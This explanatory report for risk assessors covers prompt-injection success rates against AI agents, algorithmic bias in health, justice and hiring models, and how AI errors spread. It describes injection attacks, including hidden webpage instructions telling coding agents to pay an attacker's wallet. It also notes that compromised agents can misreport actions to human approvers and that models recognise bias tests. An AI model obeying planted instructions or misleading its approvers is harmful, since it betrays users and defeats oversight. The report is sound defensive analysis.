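*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of AI agents that use web browsers, contains examples of both errors. The researchers tried a prepared injection on each of 1,024 tasks. If it failed, they revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows four of the seven agents. The middle column is calculated from the result of the first attempt using the formula, and the other columns are measurements.

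| Model | Tasks broken by the first attempt | Formula's estimate for 64 attempts | Tasks broken within 64 attempts | The same, when the attacker's goal was to change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% | 84% |

GPT-5.5 looked the safest of the seven on the first attempt, but more than twice as many of its tasks failed as the formula predicts. Sonnet 5 did worse at first but far better than any other agent afterwards. A one-attempt test therefore can't reliably rank models, let alone supply a probability for a risk register. The models differed most in the last column, which matters for severity because it covers attacks that had to change something in the application rather than just alter the agent's answer.

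The likelihood of success also depends on the environment a model works in. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the cumulative rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others.

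### What published attack success rates count

An attack success rate may be the share of attempts, scenarios or complete runs in which an attack succeeds. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition, with a $40,000 prize pool, on an arena owned by the AI security testing company Gray Swan. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used AI agents instead of people as the attackers. *INFUSE* (2026) compares models from several developers on the same tasks.

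| Test | Design | What the rate is a share of | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people, 13 models, 41 scenarios | Attempts | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model |
| OpenAI, internal test of GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacker | Queries | 0.21% |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan test of GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 selected attacks | Scenarios, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | 16 cooperating AI agents, 100 scenarios | Scenarios, within 150 queries | 13% |
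| The same | The same | Scenarios, within 320 queries | 34% |
| *INFUSE* | Average across the models tested | Attacked runs | 19.6% |

These rates are not comparable with one another, and even within one competition the rate depends on the denominator. Participants in the Gray Swan arena made 271,588 attempts, looked at the responses and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of attempts. The 2025 competition has a similar gap. Its report gives average success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct ones and 12.7% overall, but its roughly 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts.

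To succeed in the Gray Swan arena, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final response. Participants could read the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, not as a real-world frequency.

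The bound makes sense given what the attackers knew, but it does not account for their skill. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the arena. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers had succeeded in 13%.

### The latest models

In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks per query, up from 96.23%, so the share of successful attacks fell about eighteenfold. But GPT-Red, the system that supplies this test, is also the one OpenAI trains its models against. An external test using attacks from the Gray Swan arena shows a smaller gain. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results are real progress, but an assessor should give more weight to the external one because its attacks are less likely to resemble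 those used in training.

Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. For Fable 5, the version of the same model for general use, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, quotes a 0.41% success rate from the card for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The figure for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anyone who copies the 0.41% into a risk register needs to know what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of scenarios, a persistent attacker almost always fails. If it is a share of attempts, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

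Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon for the finding that attacks carried over from the Gray Swan arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They then tested whether this meant the problem was solved.

In each of the 100 scenarios, an agent carries out an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool, such as one that records a patient's blood pressure. The attacker can write text into the result of the last tool the agent uses. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams propose injections, see how close each injection came to succeeding, and share notes. Each of the sixteen has 20 tries, for a total of 320.

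Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from weaker Gemini models in every scenario for the first 150 queries. Attacks from Argon itself succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320. With a constant chance of success per query, they would have succeeded in about 26 by then, so the attack seems to have become more effective as it went on, although chance could explain part of the gap. Three models with openly available weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one scenario out of 100.

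These figures are not breach rates for Google's products, because the team switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models and the attacker received far more feedback than most real attackers would. Kurakin and colleagues also deliberately chose harmless actions, to test whether a model ignores instructions from the wrong source and not merely whether it recognises danger. A model that refuses to send money to a stranger might still book an appointment the user didn't request.

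*On Task, Off Track* (2026) found a related weakness by comparing standard attacks with attacks whose goal was wrong but close to the user's own task. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks, the success rate within three attempts rose from 2.3% for standard attacks to 32.4% for the closer ones against GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 1.5% to 7.5% against Claude Opus 5. Paying the wrong supplier resembles an accounts assistant's normal work, so a low success rate for standard attacks may be a poor guide to how often an attacker could cause it.

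A model that resists an attack can still fail the user's task. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of attacked runs, but the share of its work that met the user's request fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

### Attacks in the wild

Criminals have started to use indirect injection, but there is more evidence of their attempts than of their successes. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. In one, a fake documentation page for a programming library contained hidden instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make agents treat the copy as the official site. The attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would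 be more likely to find the pages.

Zscaler then tested both sites on its own agent, running it with each of 26 models. Four of the models made the fraudulent payment. Two others rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but none did so when they had the real site for comparison. The figure of four out of 26 doesn't measure what share of attacks succeed or how many people lost money.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July report by Check Point, another security company, in which detections of indirect injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts the company observed. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts could produce that level by itself, but a constant error rate would not explain the rise. Detections also include failed attempts and may include security teams' own tests. In August, *Cybercriminals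 Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. In OWASP's incident record, prompt injection was too rare to reach the top ten by count. That is consistent with these reports if attempts are growing quickly from a low base and most still fail or go unnoticed.

An assessor has to treat opportunistic and targeted attacks separately. An opportunistic attacker who plants text on a public page usually can't see how each agent responds, so the success rate of a fixed attack is a reasonable starting point, and k in the formula is the number of hostile pages the agent reads. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent reads 240,000 pages a year, one in 100,000 is hostile and each hostile page succeeds 2% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 240,000 × 0.00001 × 0.02, or about 0.05 a year. For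 a targeted attacker, who has chosen this company and can watch the results, the adaptive rates are a better guide. They run from 31% to 95% of tasks in BrowseSafe++. It then remains uncertain whether anyone will make the effort, which model benchmarks don't measure.

### What filters, training and permission limits leave

Filters try to detect an injection before the model acts on it. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. David C warns particularly against lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an instruction. A filter can still help. If it stops 95% of attempts and the model follows 1% of those that get through, each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is then about 5%, compared with 63% without the filter. Over a thousand attempts,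 it rises to about 39%. This assumes that an attacker doesn't learn what the filter misses. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards only lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Model training reduces the chance that an injection works when it reaches the model. OpenAI's results show how large the reduction can be, but the model remains exposed to attacks unlike those in its training. Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. Attackers also benefit from better models. Every model that Kurakin and colleagues tested was at least as vulnerable to the strongest attacker as to any other, so a success rate measured this year may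 understate next year's, even if the product hasn't changed.

Permission limits make a successful prompt injection less severe but do little to change how likely it is. A refund chatbot that can pay out at most $100, and only to the card that paid for the order, can still make improper refunds of up to $100. Fogel warns that lists of approved commands can make an attack easier when the agent's normal work already requires the commands the attacker wants. Human approval can also fail, because a compromised agent may give a misleading account of its actions. The person approving a payment should therefore see the payee and amount taken directly from the payment system, not the agent's summary.

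Monitoring can shorten an attack. David C notes that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine their text, so failed tool calls may give early warning. If a person or an automated system responds quickly, the attacker gets fewer attempts (a smaller k). Google says it protects Workspace, its office software, with layers of defences that it keeps updating as staff and outside researchers find new attacks.

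### Can system design guarantee safety?

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and expects that organisations will have to manage it as a residual risk. Fogel calls it an unsolved architectural problem. In December 2025, OpenAI said the threat to its own browser agent was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

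Other researchers try to make certain attacks impossible by restricting the system around the model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, a design in which the system works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted content. Ordinary software then carries out the steps and checks where each piece of data came from. Text in an e-mail or web page can supply a value, such as a date, but can't add a step. An online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista produced a simpler rule, that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's e-mail could then do only what the company would let a stranger do.

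The refund chatbot's fixed steps might be to look up the order, read the policy, calculate the amount and pay the original card. If ordinary code enforces these steps, text planted in a customer review cannot redirect the money to another account, however persuasive it is or however often the attacker tries. But the planted text could still lead the model to misread the order and propose the wrong amount, or to write something false in its reply.

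The two positions conflict less than they appear to, since David C also recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and restrictive designs are built on the assumption that the model can be confused. The disagreement is over how much useful work a model can do within such a design. The design works well for tasks whose steps are known in advance, but much less well when a user asks an assistant to read the morning's e-mail and do whatever the messages require, because the messages are then supposed to determine what the assistant does.

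Browser agents are even harder to restrict because they visit unfamiliar pages and may act through accounts the user has signed in to. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that injection could make such an agent extract its user's e-mails, steal personal data or reach passwords. David C advises that a task may not be a good use for a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after restricting the system.

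## When is a prediction biased, and how is bias measured?

Restricting an agent's actions does little to protect against biased prediction, because a model can disadvantage a group while doing exactly the task its deployer set. Assessors who define "bias" differently can disagree about whether a comparison between groups reveals a problem.

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average. If a lender's model predicts that 15% of borrowers will default and only 10% do, the model is statistically biased even if it makes the same error for everyone. Unequal outcomes are differences in what groups receive, such as loan approval rates of 60% for one group and 45% for another. A model with no statistical bias can still produce unequal outcomes if members of one group repay less often.

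A finding of unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion. US employment law recognises disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group. According to the National Law Review, an "adverse-impact analysis" is a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ, not a third legal theory. A measured gap therefore doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. An employer can also discriminate against a single applicant without creating a measurable gap.

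### Where the skew comes from

The simplest source of bias is unrepresentative data. A model trained on few examples from a group learns that group's patterns less well. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of face-detection software that detects Black faces poorly, probably because its developers trained it mostly on pictures of white people.

Bias can also enter through the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. Hiring models often learn from past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. For example, the vendor pymetrics screens job applicants by how they play a set of online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pymetrics builds a model for each client by comparing at least 50 current employees in the role with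 random people from its database. The model favors applicants who play like those employees, whether or not the employer chose the employees fairly.

A label can be accurate and still be a poor proxy for what the organisation cares about, and the same is true of a model's inputs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped to predict strokes. These mainly indicate that somebody sees doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who rarely do.

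Finally, a system's own decisions can shape the data it later learns from. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so a model trained on recorded crime may send patrols back to the same districts, where they record more crime again. A lender sees repayments only from the people it approves, so if its model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the lender gets no repayment data from them that could correct the mistake.

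Deleting race or sex from the data rarely solves any of these problems, because other information still reveals a person's race or sex. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often predicts race fairly accurately.

### When cost stood in for need

The best-known case of a poor proxy comes from US health care. Hospitals run care management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to select patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

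Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product. They had unusually good access, including to its inputs, scores and the outcome it was designed to predict. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

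Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

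The software didn't use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, and hospitals treated the result as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, for reasons that may include worse access to care and less trust in the health system. The score showed little racial bias as a prediction of cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validation, because cost is easy to measure and the model predicted it well.

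Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
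| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one product at one medical centre. However, the manufacturer confirmed the result by repeating the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

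Human review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those in each band whom the chronic-conditions model predicted to be sickest would have produced 26.9%. An assessor who lists "a doctor makes the final decision" as a control on bias should therefore check how often doctors depart from the score, and for which patients.

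### Three ways to measure bias

Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness. Most disputes involve three of them:

- **Selection-rate ratio:** the share of a group that receives the good outcome, divided by the share in the group that receives it most often. If an employer interviews 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio is 0.7.
- **Equal error rates:** the model makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags anyway. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.
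- **Calibration:** people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. When the model gives only a yes or no, this means that the same share of flagged people in each group turn out to be true cases, a condition known as predictive parity.

The selection-rate ratio is the easiest to calculate, because it doesn't require knowing who would have succeeded in the job. Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule's legal standing is now in doubt, because in June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the guidelines that contain it unconstitutional and, according to the National Law Review, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law planned to rescind parts of them. The ratio can still show a gap in selection rates,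 whether or not a court would accept it as evidence.

Pooling results can also hide a disparity. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers. Overall, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after correcting for multiple tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

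Bommasani and colleagues explain the discrepancy by analogy with a vendor that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, whose overall figures could still look equal. Only about 40% of applicants in their own data reported their race, and they excluded positions with too few applicants whose race was known. They expect their figures to understate the problem as a result.

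### Why the measures conflict

A model usually cannot satisfy all three measures at once when the groups have different base rates (the share of each group that truly has the outcome).

Suppose a lender's model flags applicants it predicts will default. In group A, 50 of 100 people would default, and in group B, 20 of 100 would. In both groups, the model flags 70% of the people who would default, and 70% of the people it flags would default.

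| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would default and flagged (70%) | 35 | 14 |
| All flagged, if 70% of them would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay but flagged | 15 | 6 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 15/50 = 30% | 6/80 = 7.5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is therefore four times as likely to be denied a loan as a reliable borrower in group B. The lender approves the 50 unflagged people in group A and the 80 in group B, so the selection-rate ratio is 50/80, or about 0.63, which also fails the four-fifths test.

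No cleverer model could have avoided this while keeping both 70% figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who are true cases. The identity can be derived by counting people. In a group of N people, pN are true cases, and the model flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For every true case it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who are not true cases. The number of false positives is therefore (1 − FNR)pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by (1 − p)N, the number of people who are not true cases, gives the false positive rate.

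For group A, the identity gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.43 × 0.7 = 0.3. For group B, the last two factors are the same, but p/(1 − p) is 0.25 instead of 1, so the false positive rate is 0.075. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. All three measures can be equal across groups if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

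### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova's paper was a response to an argument about COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating, and Black defendants who did reoffend were only about half as likely as White ones to have a low-risk rating.

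Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, so COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues separately showed that the scores were well calibrated. On this view, the tool would be biased if judges had to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's race, and COMPAS did not require them to.

Both sides' figures were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. By her equation, if PPV and FNR were equal for the two groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for White defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders.

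ProPublica's argument is about harm to people who would not have reoffended. If a high rating leads to higher bail or a longer sentence, a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants among them are harmed by a mistaken rating. Northpointe's argument is about how a court can interpret a rating. Equalising the error rates would have required giving up equal accuracy, so a high-risk rating would have meant a different likelihood of reoffending for each group. The identity shows that nobody could have satisfied both sides, but it doesn't show which side was right.

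It also doesn't show that the gap was harmless or entirely due to base rates. Chouldechova found a large gap even when she used a higher cut-off for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which critics had called too low. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72 times.

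The base rates are uncertain too. The data record only offences known to the authorities, and US police clear fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, the measured base rates will differ even if both groups offend at the same rate, and every measure calculated from them will be inaccurate.

### What audits of language models find

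Software for screening job applicants now often includes a language model, and the vendor Workday faces a class action over its AI screening tools. Researchers usually test language models for bias by giving them identical applications under different names, a method borrowed from field experiments on human employers.

Four audits show how much the results vary. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked models whether to call a candidate for an interview. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) stated each candidate's sex, race or disability. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) covered lending and medical triage as well as hiring. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked for a salary estimate.

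| Audit | Models | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs of candidates per model | GPT-3.5 chose White names more often, by 2.1 percentage points. Later models showed no gap or chose Black names more often, by up to 3.0 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 29 | 177 occupations | Women chosen 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, disabled candidates 6% less often than others |
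| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, from 2026 | 40,726 requests | No difference by race or sex in 36 planned comparisons, after correction for multiple tests |
| Keita and colleagues | 5, mostly older | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |

The direction of bias has changed over time. GPT-3.5, from 2023, behaved much like the employers in a US field experiment with about 83,000 applications. Those employers favoured White names by 1.6 to 2.1 points, depending on the analysis. Gao and colleagues found no later model with a significant preference for White names. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to post-training. In the ten models they compared before and after it, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled.

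The researchers suggest that developers' training data gives less coverage to disability. In the one model family whose data they could inspect, examples about how people perceive or treat disabled people were 33% less common than equivalent examples about race. This fits the results but doesn't prove the cause. The models' penalty was still much smaller than that of human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses in earlier experiments.

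The type of question may also matter. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews, yet all five models in the salary audit gave higher estimates for men. But the résumés in the salary audit differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the men's versions and "empathetic" in the women's. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

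Vohra and Ravikiran's result is the most relevant to current systems, because they tested models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The difference in shortlisting between Black and White names was 0.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Candidates listed first ranked slightly higher, and this effect was at least as large as any demographic difference. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and also found little or no bias by name. But Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and their ranking tests for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out gaps as large as those in earlier research.

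### Do résumé experiments predict real decisions?

None of the four audits followed real applicants, so they show only how models respond to a name or a stated characteristic under test conditions. There are several reasons to expect models to respond differently in actual use.

Employers add their own instructions, which can affect whether a model's predictions are biased. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models that had looked fair in a simple test. They found that adding realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a résumé audit of public chatbots, warns that its results may not carry over to vendors' hiring platforms or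 custom systems.

Models also recognise the tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models applications that were identical except for the names and asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked all such candidates equally, but possibly only because the applications were otherwise identical, since they did the same when the candidates differed in a hobby.

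A recruiter may override the model or defer to it. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that biased recommendations change the decisions of the people who review them, so a recruiter who checks the model's output may still pass on its bias. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, therefore distinguishes testing a tool from testing the outcomes of the whole hiring process.

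Swapping names also can't detect bias that comes from the rest of the application. The health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed such a test because it never used race. An assessor can use the test to look for one specific fault before launch, but needs real outcomes, broken down by group and position, to find out whether the system disadvantages anyone in practice.

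### What technical changes can fix

Collecting more examples from an underrepresented group can improve accuracy for that group without making the model worse for others, though it costs money and may require sensitive information. More data won't help if the label is wrong. If a hospital uses a model of cost to judge who needs care, adding millions of patients would improve its predictions of cost, but cost would still be the wrong thing to predict. Choosing a new label can remove much of the bias, as the health-care case shows, but the model will then predict the old label less accurately.

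Developers can also change the training objective to penalize the model for treating groups differently as well as for making mistakes. This generally reduces accuracy somewhat, because the model can no longer use some patterns that were useful but unevenly distributed across groups. The reduction in bias may also fail to carry over to real use. The company pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before release, yet Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact. One possible reason is that job applicants differed from the people in the data pymetrics used for its checks.

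The easiest way to reduce bias in a language model is to instruct it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions stopped working once they added realistic details. They had more success neutralising the patterns in the model's internal activity that represented race and gender. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1 point, while largely preserving performance. Like similar controls on hallucination, the method requires access to the model's internals.

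Adjusting the threshold, the score at which the model flags someone, requires no retraining. But it mostly exchanges one kind of unfairness for another. In the loan example, the lender has these options:

- **Equal false positive rates, with flags equally accurate.** To bring group A's false positive rate down to 7.5%, the model could flag only 17.5% of the people in that group who would default, compared with 70% before. It would miss about 41 of the 50.
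- **Equal rates for both kinds of error.** If group B's error rates rose to match group A's, the model would wrongly flag 24 people in group B instead of 6. Only 37% of those it flagged in group B would default, compared with 70% in group A.
- **Equal selection rates.** If the model flagged 35 people in each group, at least 15 of those in group B would be reliable borrowers, because only 20 people in that group would default.

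Chouldechova calculates a similar trade-off for COMPAS. Matching false positive rates across groups while keeping high-risk ratings equally accurate would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that letting the ratings' accuracy differ between groups may sometimes be better, since even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates. Setting a separate threshold for each group also means treating people with the same score differently because of their group, which the law sometimes forbids.

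The one solution to the loan example that makes nobody worse off is to predict more accurately for group A. If the lender found better information about those applicants, such as their record of paying rent, it could reduce both kinds of error for them without changing its predictions for group B. Assessors should look for such improvements before accepting a trade-off.

### Choosing a measure

Mathematics can show which measures are compatible, but not which one an organisation should satisfy. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends on what happens to people who are flagged and who is harmed by a mistake. In the health-care programme, flagged patients get help, so the worst error is to overlook a sick patient, and the false negative rate matters most. When a flag can keep someone in jail, the false positive rate matters more.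 A court may reasonably insist on calibration too, because a judge has to know what a score means.

People who agree on the consequences can still disagree about how to measure bias. Requiring equal error rates means taking the recorded outcomes as given. Kusner and Loftus object that those outcomes may result from unfair treatment, as when employers discriminate against disabled people, who then find it harder to repay a loan. Requiring equal selection rates avoids relying on those outcomes, but can mean lending to people who can't repay, and a default harms the borrower as well as the lender.

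A risk register entry that reads only "tested for bias: passed" leaves out this choice. The entry should include the measure, the groups, the threshold, the results on the measures the organisation decided against, and who made the decision and why. For the loan model, it might record that the credit committee chose to limit the refusal of reliable applicants in group A and accepted more defaults as a result. It should also state where the base rates came from. If they come only from people the lender has already lent to, nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

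## How do these failures disrupt operations and set off one another?

A wrong output disrupts an organisation only once a person or software acts on it. Suppose the refund chatbot proposes a payment, a clerk checks it and the payment system sends the money. Later, someone notices that the payment was wrong, and the company recovers the money and fixes the cause. The company can stop an error at any of these steps, but doing so usually costs more at later steps.

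The number of wrong payments that go out before anyone intervenes is roughly:

proposals per day × error rate × share of errors the clerk misses × days until detection

In an invented example, a model makes 500 payment proposals a day, 1% of them wrong, and a clerk misses one error in five. If the company takes 60 days to detect the problem, it makes 60 wrong payments, or 300 without the clerk. If it keeps the clerk and detects the problem after six days, it makes only six. In this example, detecting the problem ten times sooner therefore prevents as many wrong payments as cutting the model's error rate to a tenth.

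Speed and scale increase the first factor. At 5,000 proposals a day, the same system makes 600 wrong payments in 60 days, and probably more, because a clerk with less time for each proposal will miss a larger share of the errors. The formula also leaves out how hard each action is to undo. A company can often get a mistaken refund back, but it can't make a file secret again after an outsider has copied it. Human approval is therefore most valuable before irreversible actions, while timely monitoring may be enough for the rest.

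Detection is often slow because a false answer looks like a true one and triggers no error message. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that thousands of interactions may go subtly wrong before monitoring detects the problem, and that a cloud provider's update can change a model's behaviour without the customer noticing. They write from experience in software consulting and give no measurements.

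Errors also spread beyond the system that made them. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists "cascading failures" among the hazards of AI agents, meaning that inaccurate information goes uncorrected and leads to further errors. If the chatbot's wrong refunds enter the accounts, next year's budget may rely on them, and repairing the chatbot won't correct the budget. The paper recommends limiting each agent's role and access, partly to contain failures.

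### How well do people catch AI errors?

Many risk registers list human review as the main control. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two ways it fails: a person follows wrong advice (an error of commission) or misses a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). Researchers call the underlying tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence "automation bias".

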